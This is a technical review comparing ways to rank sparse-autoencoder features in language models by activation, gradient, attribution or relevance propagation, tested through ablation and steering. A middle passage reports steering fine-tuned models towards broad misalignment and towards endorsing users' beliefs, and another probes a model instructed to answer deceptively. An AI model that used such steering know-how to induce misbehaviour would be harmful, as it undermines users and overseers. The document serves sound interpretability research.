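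The argument requires that the output be a fixed, smooth function of the activations that doesn't grow too fast, and that the intervention keep the SAE's error term. The observer must be trying to predict the model's own output, possibly rescaled or with random noise, and the edits and gradients must have finite variance. The most important assumption is that if a function F counts as possible, so does F plus any linear function. Limiting how sharply F may curve doesn't rule out these functions, because a linear term adds no curvature.

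Guo and colleagues adapted this construction from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), which used it against gradients. That paper shows that someone can manipulate a classifier's gradient-based explanations, and proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which the data vary. The two uses are compatible because a gradient partly describes how a model would respond to activations that natural prompts never produce. This information is a distraction when explaining ordinary behaviour, but essential to someone who plans to steer the model.

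### Why a probe's prediction differs from the gradient's

A correlation has no units of output, so comparing it with an intervention requires converting it into a prediction. Guo and colleagues fit a line that predicts the output from the activations' projection onto a feature's decoder direction at the last token. They multiply the line's slope by the average change that the intervention makes to this projection. The difference between this prediction and the first-order effect then splits exactly into three parts:

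probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + unread edits − covariance

In the paper these are the Stein residual, the omitted-variable term and the edit-gradient covariance. Each column below isolates one of them, using examples from the paper. The last row is an addition that shows the actual effect. The two values in each column are equally common.

| | Curvature | Unread edits | Covariance |
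|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | −1 or 1 | (−1, −1) or (1, 1) | 0 or 2 |
| Output | x³ | x_2 | x²/4 |
| Intervention | Add 1 | Add 1 to x_1 | Set x to 0 |
| Probe's prediction | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First-order effect | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Actual average effect | 4 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the output curves as a feature changes, the probe's slope can differ from the gradient, because the probe fits a line across prompts while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. Suppose an SAE feature is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, and the output rises in an S-shape between those values. The probe's line has a clear slope, but the gradient is close to zero at every prompt.

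The unread-edits term arises because a probe attributes to a feature everything that varies with it, including activations that the intervention doesn't change. In SAE experiments, the probe often covers only the last token, while ablation also removes the feature from earlier tokens. If a feature is never active on the last token, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect, even if the real effect is large.

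The covariance term is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity to the feature. Zero ablation makes its largest edits on the prompts where the feature is most active. If the output is also most sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient misses part of the first-order effect. Features that fire rarely are especially prone to this error because their activations vary so much relative to their average. In the experiments, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the selected features, depending on the model. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so its covariance term is zero.

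The last row of the table shows that the probe can be more accurate than the gradient. In the covariance example, the probe's prediction of −0.5 is exactly right, while the gradient's is twice as large as it should be. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but only real interventions can show which is closer to the truth.

### The experiments

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, adding numbers and completing sentences with the right name. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, divided by its standard deviation within the task.

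They made most comparisons only among prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens. Otherwise the probe would mostly have measured differences between answers. In the median case, differences in answer and length accounted for 63% to 82% of the slope of a probe fitted to a whole task. They chose features from activations using FDFI, a measure of feature importance that takes correlations between features into account.

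In this study's "Turkish" example, gradients predicted the effects of both ablations well. They predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations for the feature that FDFI ranked first and 0.224 for the feature it ranked 23rd, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The two features kept this order on prompts about Lebanon and Italy, but neither ablation changed the answer's probability by more than 1.4 percentage points on those prompts. The rule for choosing this example also required gradients to outperform FDFI on the task.

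For the features that FDFI selected, average sensitivity was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Noisy slopes could also produce small ratios, so Guo and colleagues simulated the ratios that noise would produce if sensitivity and slope were equal. In all 20,000 simulations for each model, the typical ratio was larger than the observed one. The evidence about signs is weaker. The slope and the sensitivity had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of features, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Of the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

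The size of the gap matters less for rankings than it may seem, because ranking features by correlation only requires getting their order right, not that each slope equal a steering effect. If every slope were 30 times too large, the ranking would still be correct.

With very small steps, the gradient predicted the steering effect almost perfectly for all 380 features tested. This is mostly a check that the gradients were correct, since the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are a better test. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by an amount equal to each feature's maximum activation, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 95% to 98% of them, and the probe did so for 65% to 83%. The gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of features, and for 65% to 74% at five times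 the maximum activation. These figures average the effects of steering in both directions, which cancels some of the curvature, so the estimates could be worse for steering in only one direction.

For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues tested how often each score ranked the feature with the largest steering response first among the features FDFI had selected. When they steered at the maximum activation, sensitivity did so in 16 cases, FDFI's own statistic in 3 and the probe's slope in 1. Random choice would succeed in about 3. At five times the maximum, sensitivity succeeded in only 5. The test shows that FDFI's ranking is a poor guide within its shortlist, but it doesn't measure whether the shortlist is better than a random sample of the dictionary.

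Gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from guessing because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive on the last token. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe's prediction was zero or negligible for about a third of the selected features, even though the first-order effect was not.

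A probe that averages over tokens mostly avoids this blind spot. Guo and colleagues tried two such probes, and the probes' predictions still had the opposite sign from the first-order effect in about 16% of cases for Llama, 34% to 40% for GPT-2 and around half for the Gemma models. So for Gemma, at least, looking at the wrong token isn't the only cause of the poor results.

Finally, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set of features together on held-out prompts. The differences below are in standard deviations of the output.

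| Method compared with gradients | Average advantage of gradients | Cases where gradients did better |
|---|---|---|
| Probe slope | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between averages | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The advantage over FDFI is uncertain, because the confidence interval for it includes zero and FDFI did better on average in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, there is no advantage over the difference between averages, which compares activations on prompts with high and low outputs.

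The test also favours gradients for a reason that has little to do with activations. The gradient method chose the set with the largest total predicted effect, so its features tend to push the output in the same direction. The correlation, rank-test, slope and difference methods chose the features with the largest scores regardless of sign, so the features' effects can partly cancel. A fairer comparison would have these methods choose features with the same sign too. Gradients would probably keep some of their advantage, because they also did better in the tests on single features, but we can't tell how much from these results.

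### How far the argument reaches

In the experiments, at least 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V. Almost any direction would have been mostly outside V, because each group had at most eleven prompts. The differences between their activations span at most ten dimensions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions at every token.

More varied prompts would enlarge V, and once V contains the edit, the proposition no longer applies. If natural activations filled a whole region of the space, the outputs across that region would determine the gradient inside it, so one could in principle recover the first-order effect from activations and outputs. In practice, this would mean estimating a function of thousands of variables from examples, when a single backward pass gives the answer for each prompt. The usual rankings instead score features one at a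 time, so they would still struggle to separate two features that nearly always occur together.

The class of possible functions is also very broad, including both models that ignore a direction and models that respond to it enormously. Knowing more about the model can narrow the class. For example, a bound on the gradient's size would restrict the first-order effect to a finite range, though the range might still include both signs. The argument that training removes strong signals that no later layer uses also narrows the class. The proposition doesn't refute that argument, but it does show that a case for activation rankings needs a premise like it, which the activation data can't provide.

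Activation data can correlate with an effect without determining it. The probe predicted the direction of steering effects correctly 65% to 83% of the time, and OpenAI found the toxic persona feature in a shortlist based on activations. Both results suggest that such correlations are common. Belinkov also cites work in which models were more likely to rely on a property when probes could extract it easily. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that steering with the difference between two sets of activations works more reliably when the sets are well separated. Activations could be a useful guide where such correlations exist, but researchers have to establish the correlations with interventions first, and the correlations might not hold for a different model or layer.

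Output effects are similarly limited as evidence of what a model represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many different directions have the same effect on behaviour, because a model's output doesn't respond to many changes in its activations. For example, if the gradient is (2, 0), the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have a sensitivity of 1.2, though they are very different. A gradient can therefore show that the output responds to a feature's direction without showing that the model treats that direction as a unit. Heimersheim's objection still applies, since a direction that an SAE learned only because it was common in the data could also have a large gradient.

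## What happens when the chosen features are removed or steered

Researchers compare two feature rankings by removing the same number of top features from each, or steering with them, and seeing which set changes the output more. Ideally, both rankings use the same information and the edits are similar in size, because removing a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more than removing a weakly active one. Published comparisons usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

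### Removing the features behind an answer

Shu and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions whose answers appear in the passage. One question, about a passage on precipitation, asks what makes precipitation fall (gravity). They kept only the questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. For each question, they ranked the features of a layer 9 SAE once by attribution to the answer and once by activation, each averaged over the prompt's tokens. They then set the top features to zero at every token and counted the answers that were still exactly right.

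| Features removed | Still right, chosen by mean activation | Still right, chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| About 51 | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Removing ten features chosen by attribution did slightly more damage than removing 51 chosen by activation. In the last row, the number of features removed is half the number active on the final token. At that size, the two sets had only 18% of their features in common. The size of the edits can't explain the difference in damage, because the activation ranking favors the features whose removal changes the residual stream most.

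The gap was wider at later layers. When Shu and colleagues again removed half as many features as were active, the model answered 74% of questions correctly at layer 20 and 70% at layer 31 if the features were chosen by activation, but only 9% and 7% if they were chosen by attribution. Exact matching somewhat exaggerates the damage, since the answers at layer 20 after removal by attribution still had a word-overlap score (F1) of 38%. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B, where 80% of answers survived removal of the ten most active features and 58% survived removal of the ten with the highest attribution.

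The comparison favors attribution for reasons that have little to do with gradients. Only the attribution ranking used the correct answer. It also picked only features with a positive influence on that answer, so removing them should always hurt performance. The most active features probably include some that made the correct answer less likely, and removing those would help the model. A fairer activation ranking might have compared each feature's activation on one question with its activation on other questions about the same passage. The experiment also had no control with random active features, and the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term.

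Shu and colleagues also tried to make the model answer a different question from the one in the prompt. They removed the top features for the original question and inserted the top features for another question about the same passage. With ten features chosen by attribution, the model gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% for ten chosen by activation. Larger sets did worse, but attribution beat activation at every size. The low success rates, 8.0% at best, suggest that knowing which features supported an answer is far from enough to produce that answer when the prompt asks a different question.

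### Steering towards misbehaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two kinds of ranking on unwanted behaviour. In their first case, a model became broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the aligned and misaligned answers. They also took the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a separate aligned one, which is how OpenAI had earlier found the toxic persona feature. They then used each feature to steer the misaligned model away from misalignment or the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the answers.

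In the second case, for which they collected 148 pairs, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the attribution list had more features that could steer the behaviour, in either direction, than the activation list, and a larger average effect.

The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it also increased misbehaviour more than steering with any other feature on either list. Misalignment rose by 53% in the first case, and undesirable validation rose by 40% in the second. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory writing. A grader might mark almost any inflammatory answer as misaligned, so the steering result alone doesn't show that the two behaviours had a common cause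 in the unsteered models. The attribution result is better evidence of a common cause because it concerns answers the models gave without steering.

The two lists differ in more than the use of a gradient, because the attribution list compares two answers from one model, while the activation list compares two models. Fine-tuning may change many features that have nothing to do with misalignment, such as features for medical topics, and these would take up places on the activation list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activation list to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes more behaviours. Such a result would be evidence against comparing models, but not necessarily against ranking features by activation.

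This mismatch was partly unavoidable. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the difference in activation on that prompt would be zero for all two million features and could not be used to rank them. Comparing activations on the tokens of the answers would have been a closer match. Another option would be to compare prompts that often lead to misaligned answers with similar prompts that rarely do.

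Steering is also a slightly odd test of attribution, because attribution estimates what a feature contributed to an answer the model gave. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that the gradient alone is a better guide to which features could steer the model towards an answer, but they don't include a ranking by gradient alone in their comparison.

### Sensitivity without activation

Tiwari and colleagues tested sensitivity by itself, using ablation. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively. Their output metric was the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". They also used a truth probe, a direction w in the layer 20 activations that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

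They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at that layer by sensitivity, using the average absolute gradient, and by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|. Neither score includes the feature's activation. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The rankings are therefore related, but most of the features most aligned with the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

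Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". They also measured the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped | Change in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
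| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Sensitivity did no better than probe alignment. One likely reason is that some of the most sensitive features were inactive, like feature 3 in the first invented example. Another is that the ranking used absolute gradients, so it mixed features that favor "True" with features that favor "False", and the effects of removing them partly canceled.

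The most effective set in this experiment was chosen using activations and a label, without gradients from the model, and it clearly outperformed the set ranked by gradients. To build the mask, Tiwari and colleagues gave each feature a weight a_i between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights so that the sum of a_i f_i (w·d_i) over all features reproduced the probe's output. A penalty pushed most of the weights towards zero. The mask therefore selects features that are active on these statements and aligned with the probe. Ablating 16 of them flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%.

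The comparison leaves out attribution, so it doesn't show that gradients don't help. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's activation would have taken almost no extra compute and would have given inactive features a score of zero. The set of features high on both rankings hints at how attribution might have done. Tiwari and colleagues say this set succeeds because it keeps only features that are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity directly. Probe alignment may stand in for activity, since a probe fitted to the activations tends to pick up directions that vary on these statements. The 16 features most aligned with the probe were certainly active, since ablating them removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length. Ablating the 16 features high on both rankings removed only 5.7% but flipped twice as many answers, as one would expect if a feature has to be both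 active and connected to the output to affect the answer.

The experiment covers one model, one layer and one SAE. In a run on 800 statements, ablating the features high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards "True", and removing them doesn't make it more honest. Removing more features doesn't always flip more answers. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features high on both rankings, in order, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones pushed the other way.

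When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and an equal number that ranked high only in probe alignment flipped 8.5%. This gap is narrower than the one in the table. The random features are a weak control, since most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt.

### Choosing features by activation alone

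Several studies rank features by activation, remove the top ones and compare the damage with that from removing random features. These studies show whether high activation predicts greater damage, but they don't test gradients.

In Jin and colleagues' robot experiments, the effect of zeroing features depended on the part of the model. Zeroing almost any of the most active features in π0.5's movement generator eliminated nearly all success, while the same edit in its vision and language component barely affected success. They think this is because that component affects movement only indirectly. In OpenVLA, zeroing the most active features did much less damage than zeroing those with the best-timed activations, and zeroing random features did none. Nearly all of the damage from zeroing the five best-timed features came from three of them.

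The collapse in the movement generator is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems. At one layer, only about 150 of the SAE's 1,024 features are ever active, and 64 are active on a typical token, so the average live feature is active on about 40% of tokens. Setting such a feature to zero puts the model in an unusual state, and at this layer zeroing even random live features lowered success by 23 points. When Jin and colleagues scaled features down gradually instead, success fell from normal to near zero over a narrow range of scaling.

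They also found that success rates can miss a feature's effect. When one feature was amplified by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but the robot still succeeded in all 30 trials. That feature came from the random sample rather than from any ranking.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising an internal state, without writing out any reasoning. They zeroed either the 50 SAE features with the highest activations or 50 random ones.

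| Change in percentage points | Top 50 by activation | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku: cells correct | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze: valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2: colored cells correct | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang wondered whether the model's unusual training, which sends gradients only through the last step of its computation, explained this. They trained a second version on Sudoku with gradients through more steps. In that version, removing the 50 most active features lowered the score by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 29.63.

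Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. But the figures for strong and random features are so close that imperfect reconstruction may explain them instead. The model continues from the SAE's edited reconstruction, and the changes are measured against the unedited model, so both columns include any damage from the reconstruction itself. If that damage is most of the total, the choice of features would hardly matter. The ARC-AGI-2 result fits this explanation, since it would be strange if removing 50 strong features hurt accuracy as much as removing 50 random ones. A run with the reconstruction but no features removed would separate the two effects. The study shows that high activation wasn't a useful guide for choosing features, but it doesn't rule out other rankings. Rodrigues and Kang suggest trying attribution next.

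*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* has a better control. It ablates features associated with learning a task from examples in the prompt, while keeping the error term. On one task, ablating nine such features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly lowered it only to 93.6%. The difference was clearly not due to how active the features were. Across tasks and SAE designs, the drop in accuracy ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 points.

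Something similar happens when researchers steer with several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the top k features. With most of them, steering improves quickly at first and then roughly levels off, and it doesn't keep improving with any of them as k grows, probably because features with little effect, or the wrong one, begin to outweigh the useful ones. Researchers can filter features more directly with a trial intervention. Arad and colleagues found that even a very low cutoff on their output score excluded about 60% of features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) instead chooses features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and reports an average improvement in steering of 52.52% over the strongest alternative.

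A large ablation effect can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. In GPT-2, about 97% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction, and each SAE rebuilt that direction from a different group of features whose other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and can cause a lot of damage. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem, which is somewhat reassuring about the experiments by Shu and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues.

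### When steering contradicts the label

An activation ranking can find a feature that matters and still give the wrong idea of what it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* studies how three small chat models answer open questions such as "What fascinates you?". Each model tends to use a particular vocabulary in these answers, which in Qwen3 1.7B is that of philosophy of mind. The study ranked features by how much more active they were on answers with this vocabulary, and then steered with them. In all three models, suppressing a top-ranked feature reduced the vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate, so the ranking did find features that matter.

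The feature labels were less reliable. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is most active on text in which the model says that it is only an AI. Subtracting this feature at about a quarter of the residual stream's usual length lowered the rate of such disclaimers from 97% to 61%, but it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. A label based on the feature's most active text would predict only the drop in disclaimers. The text remained as coherent as normal by the study's measures.

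This is the study's only clean example. Steering a similar feature in Qwen replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. A search through the other top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example. The usual automatic checks missed the breakdown in many of the repetitive answers, so other steering studies that rely on these checks may overstate how well their features work.

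The same study shows that testing features one at a time can understate their importance. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at moderate strength left recipes and car instructions intact. Suppressing all three together produced, in 7 of 72 answers, the layout of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. Suppressing other groups of three features did this in none of 360 answers. Seven answers is not many, but the result suggests that features can stand in for one another, which testing a ranking only by single ablations would miss.

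*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each model and layer, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest standardized difference in activation between the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the model and layer. For each of 248 of the remaining features, a language model produced ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. Many of the features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

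The standard is strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and few features of any kind might pass. The test also covers only what activates the features, not whether the model uses them. To test whether it does, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three features at twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, though the paper describes the steering effects as minimal changes or degradations. There was no comparison with a random direction, so it's unclear whether those features matter for answering the questions or whether steering that strongly in any direction would have lowered accuracy as much.

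### When activation rankings mislead

An invented example based on the precipitation passage shows how different ways of ranking features by activation can fail. The model is asked what makes precipitation fall, and M is the log-probability of "gravity". The third column subtracts each feature's usual activation, and the fourth subtracts its activation when the question is about graupel instead.

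| Feature | Activation | Minus usual level | Minus level on graupel question | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Weather | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| The word "fall" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Physical causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ranking by activation puts the feature for English prose first, because it is strongly active on almost every text. Subtracting its usual activation removes it from the top, and the weather feature comes first instead. Comparing activations between the two questions removes the weather feature too, since both questions are about the same passage, and the feature for the word "fall" comes first. No activation ranking in the table puts the feature for physical causes first, although it contributes most to the answer.

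Features that are always on seem to explain the poor result for OpenVLA. The features most active near key moments were 95% the same as those most active over the whole task, so that ranking found almost nothing specific to those moments. The timing score subtracts a feature's average over the surrounding period before checking for a pulse or step. Its top features overlapped with the others by only 5%, and zeroing them did more than four times as much damage. Always-on features can still be necessary, as they probably are in π0.5's movement generator, but a feature whose activation hardly changes can't explain why the robot did one thing rather than another.

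Features that track the topic are a likely reason for the gap that Shu and colleagues found. The most active features barely changed between questions about the same passage, although the answers did. Similarly, the features that Ma and colleagues studied follow the wording of reasoning more closely than the reasoning itself. A closer comparison can remove many such features. Tiwari and colleagues' mask did well without gradients, perhaps because it was built around a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and removing that direction was already enough to change many answers.

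Small but influential features are harder to find this way, because activations don't measure how strongly the output responds to a feature. Examples include the California feature in the Kobe Bryant example and the feature that Guo and colleagues found to be lowering the probability of "Turkish". A better contrast might move such a feature up the list, but only if its activation differs more than the activations of features that don't matter.

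## When a gradient misjudges the effect of removing a feature

Attribution assumes that the slope is constant between a feature's current value and its baseline. Researchers who accept only interventions as evidence object that removing a feature is often a large change, and that a transformer contains many functions whose slope varies over that range. A feature on a flat stretch of such a function can be essential to the output and still have a gradient of zero.

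### Saturation and redundancy

Suppose M = min(f, 1), so M rises with the feature's activation f until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At f = 2, small changes in f don't change M, so the feature's sensitivity and attribution are both 0. Yet setting f to zero lowers M from 1 to 0. This failure is usually called saturation.

Attribution can also overestimate the effect of removing a feature when the metric curves the other way. If M = f² and f = 2, the slope is 4 and the attribution is 8, but removing the feature lowers M by only 4. Syed and colleagues found that a curve of this kind led attribution to overestimate the importance of one connection, an outlier in their data. Across the connections they tested, attribution explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of patching. They also suggest that attribution makes connections look about twice as important as they are, because the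 best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53. That inference is shaky, because noise alone could produce such a slope. If the two scores had the same spread, a line explaining 27% of the variance would have a slope of √0.27, or 0.52.

Redundancy is harder to deal with because ablating features one at a time can miss their effect, just as the gradient does. Let M = min(f_1 + f_2, 1), with both features at 1. The sum is 2, so both gradients are 0. Removing either feature leaves a sum of 1 and doesn't change M, but removing both lowers M to 0. Something similar may have happened in the steering study in which Qwen still produced recipes when any one of three features was suppressed, but not always when all three were.

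Testing groups of features would solve this, but there are too many groups. With 300 active features at one token, there are 44,850 pairs. Kramár and colleagues describe a method that could help, though they designed it to find the effects of single components. They patch random subsets of components, then compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. Suppose each subset includes each feature with probability p. In the example, subsets that include feature 1 lower M by p on average, because M falls only if the subset also includes feature 2. Subsets without feature 1 have no effect, so feature 1 gets a score of p instead of 0. The same is true of feature 2. Kramár and colleagues treat this kind of interaction as a small bias, but it is useful for finding redundant features.

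### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Saturation is common in attention. An attention head turns its scores for the available tokens into weights with a softmax, which makes the weights positive and gives them a sum of 1. If only one token's score varies, that token's weight follows an S-shaped curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the token's score minus a constant that depends on the other tokens. Suppose that s is 6 and that removing a feature lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. But the slope at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.

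When Kramár and colleagues compared attribution with patching in Pythia-12B, attribution badly underestimated the effects of many query and key vectors. Patching many of these vectors changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if saturation caused the errors. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, the correction would use the true drop of 0.878. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. The fix is less complete for an SAE feature in the residual stream, because the feature can reach many heads in many later layers and correcting one softmax corrects the estimate for only part of its effect.

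Attribution can also fail when a feature affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a feature raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the attribution is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with a procedure they call GradDrop. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, calculate an attribution each time, add the absolute values, and divide by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has ten layers and a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.1. The sum is 10.8, and dividing it by nine gives 1.2. This is so close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence,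 but the component no longer looks negligible.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer. It is also less useful for averages over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that attribution had missed most badly and GradDrop had recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect paths. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

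The full method, AtP*, combines both corrections. In models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution already identified important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, and that AtP* missed fewer of them. They tested attention components and neurons, not SAE features.

### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, uses the average slope between the baseline f_0 and the current value f:

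score = (f − f_0) × (average of ∂M/∂f between f_0 and f)

When M = min(f, 1) and f falls from 2 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the exact effect of removal. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, averaging slopes along the path gives the right answer for any continuous curve of this kind if we use enough points and change only that feature.

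Another remedy is to stay at the current value and add the curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope itself changes:

change in M ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

where δ is the change in the feature. For M = min(f, 1) this doesn't help. The curve is flat on both sides of f = 2, so the curvature there is zero, and the correction adds nothing. All the bending happens at the kink at f = 1.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example without a kink, in which M = 1 − e^(−5f) and f falls from 1 to 0. The table compares the predicted falls in M. The five-step method splits the path into five equal steps and uses the slope and curvature at the start of each.

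| Method | M = min(f, 1), f from 2 to 0 | M = 1 − e^(−5f), f from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 0.034 |
| Slope and curvature | 0 | 0.118 |
| Slope and curvature, five steps | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1 | 0.983 |
| Actual removal | 1 | 0.993 |

Even on a smooth curve, a single second-order correction recovers only about an eighth of the effect, because the curve bends most near zero, far from where the calculation starts.

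When integrated gradients moves each feature separately, it takes several backward passes per feature, while ablating a feature takes one forward pass. Since measuring the effect directly takes less compute, there is no reason to approximate it this way.

Researchers can save compute by moving all the features from their current values to the baseline together, so that they share the same passes, but each score then measures a feature's share of the effect of removing them all. In the redundancy example, moving the features one at a time gives each a score of 0, which matches the single ablations. Moving them together gives each a score of 0.5, so the scores add up to the effect of removing both. The joint version is therefore better for finding redundant features but worse for predicting the effect of a single ablation.

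### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation began in 2015 as a way to explain image classifiers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to patching. The method changes only the backward pass, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes. For an activation function σ with input u, it replaces the local slope with σ(u)/u, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. It also treats the scaling in normalization layers as a constant.

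For M = min(f, 1) at f = 2, this rule gives a slope of ½ and a score of ½ × 2 = 1, the exact effect of removing f. In the redundancy example it gives each feature 0.5, like the joint version of integrated gradients. But the rule's straight line starts from a baseline of zero, so its slope can be wrong for smaller changes. If an intervention lowers f from 2 to 1.5, M stays at 1. Ordinary attribution correctly predicts no change, while the new slope predicts a fall of 0.25.

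Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompts of the kind "When John and Mary went to the store".

| Component | Correlation for attribution | Correlation for relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs, GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Residual stream, GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| Attention outputs, GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Residual stream, Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 |
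| Residual stream, Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 |

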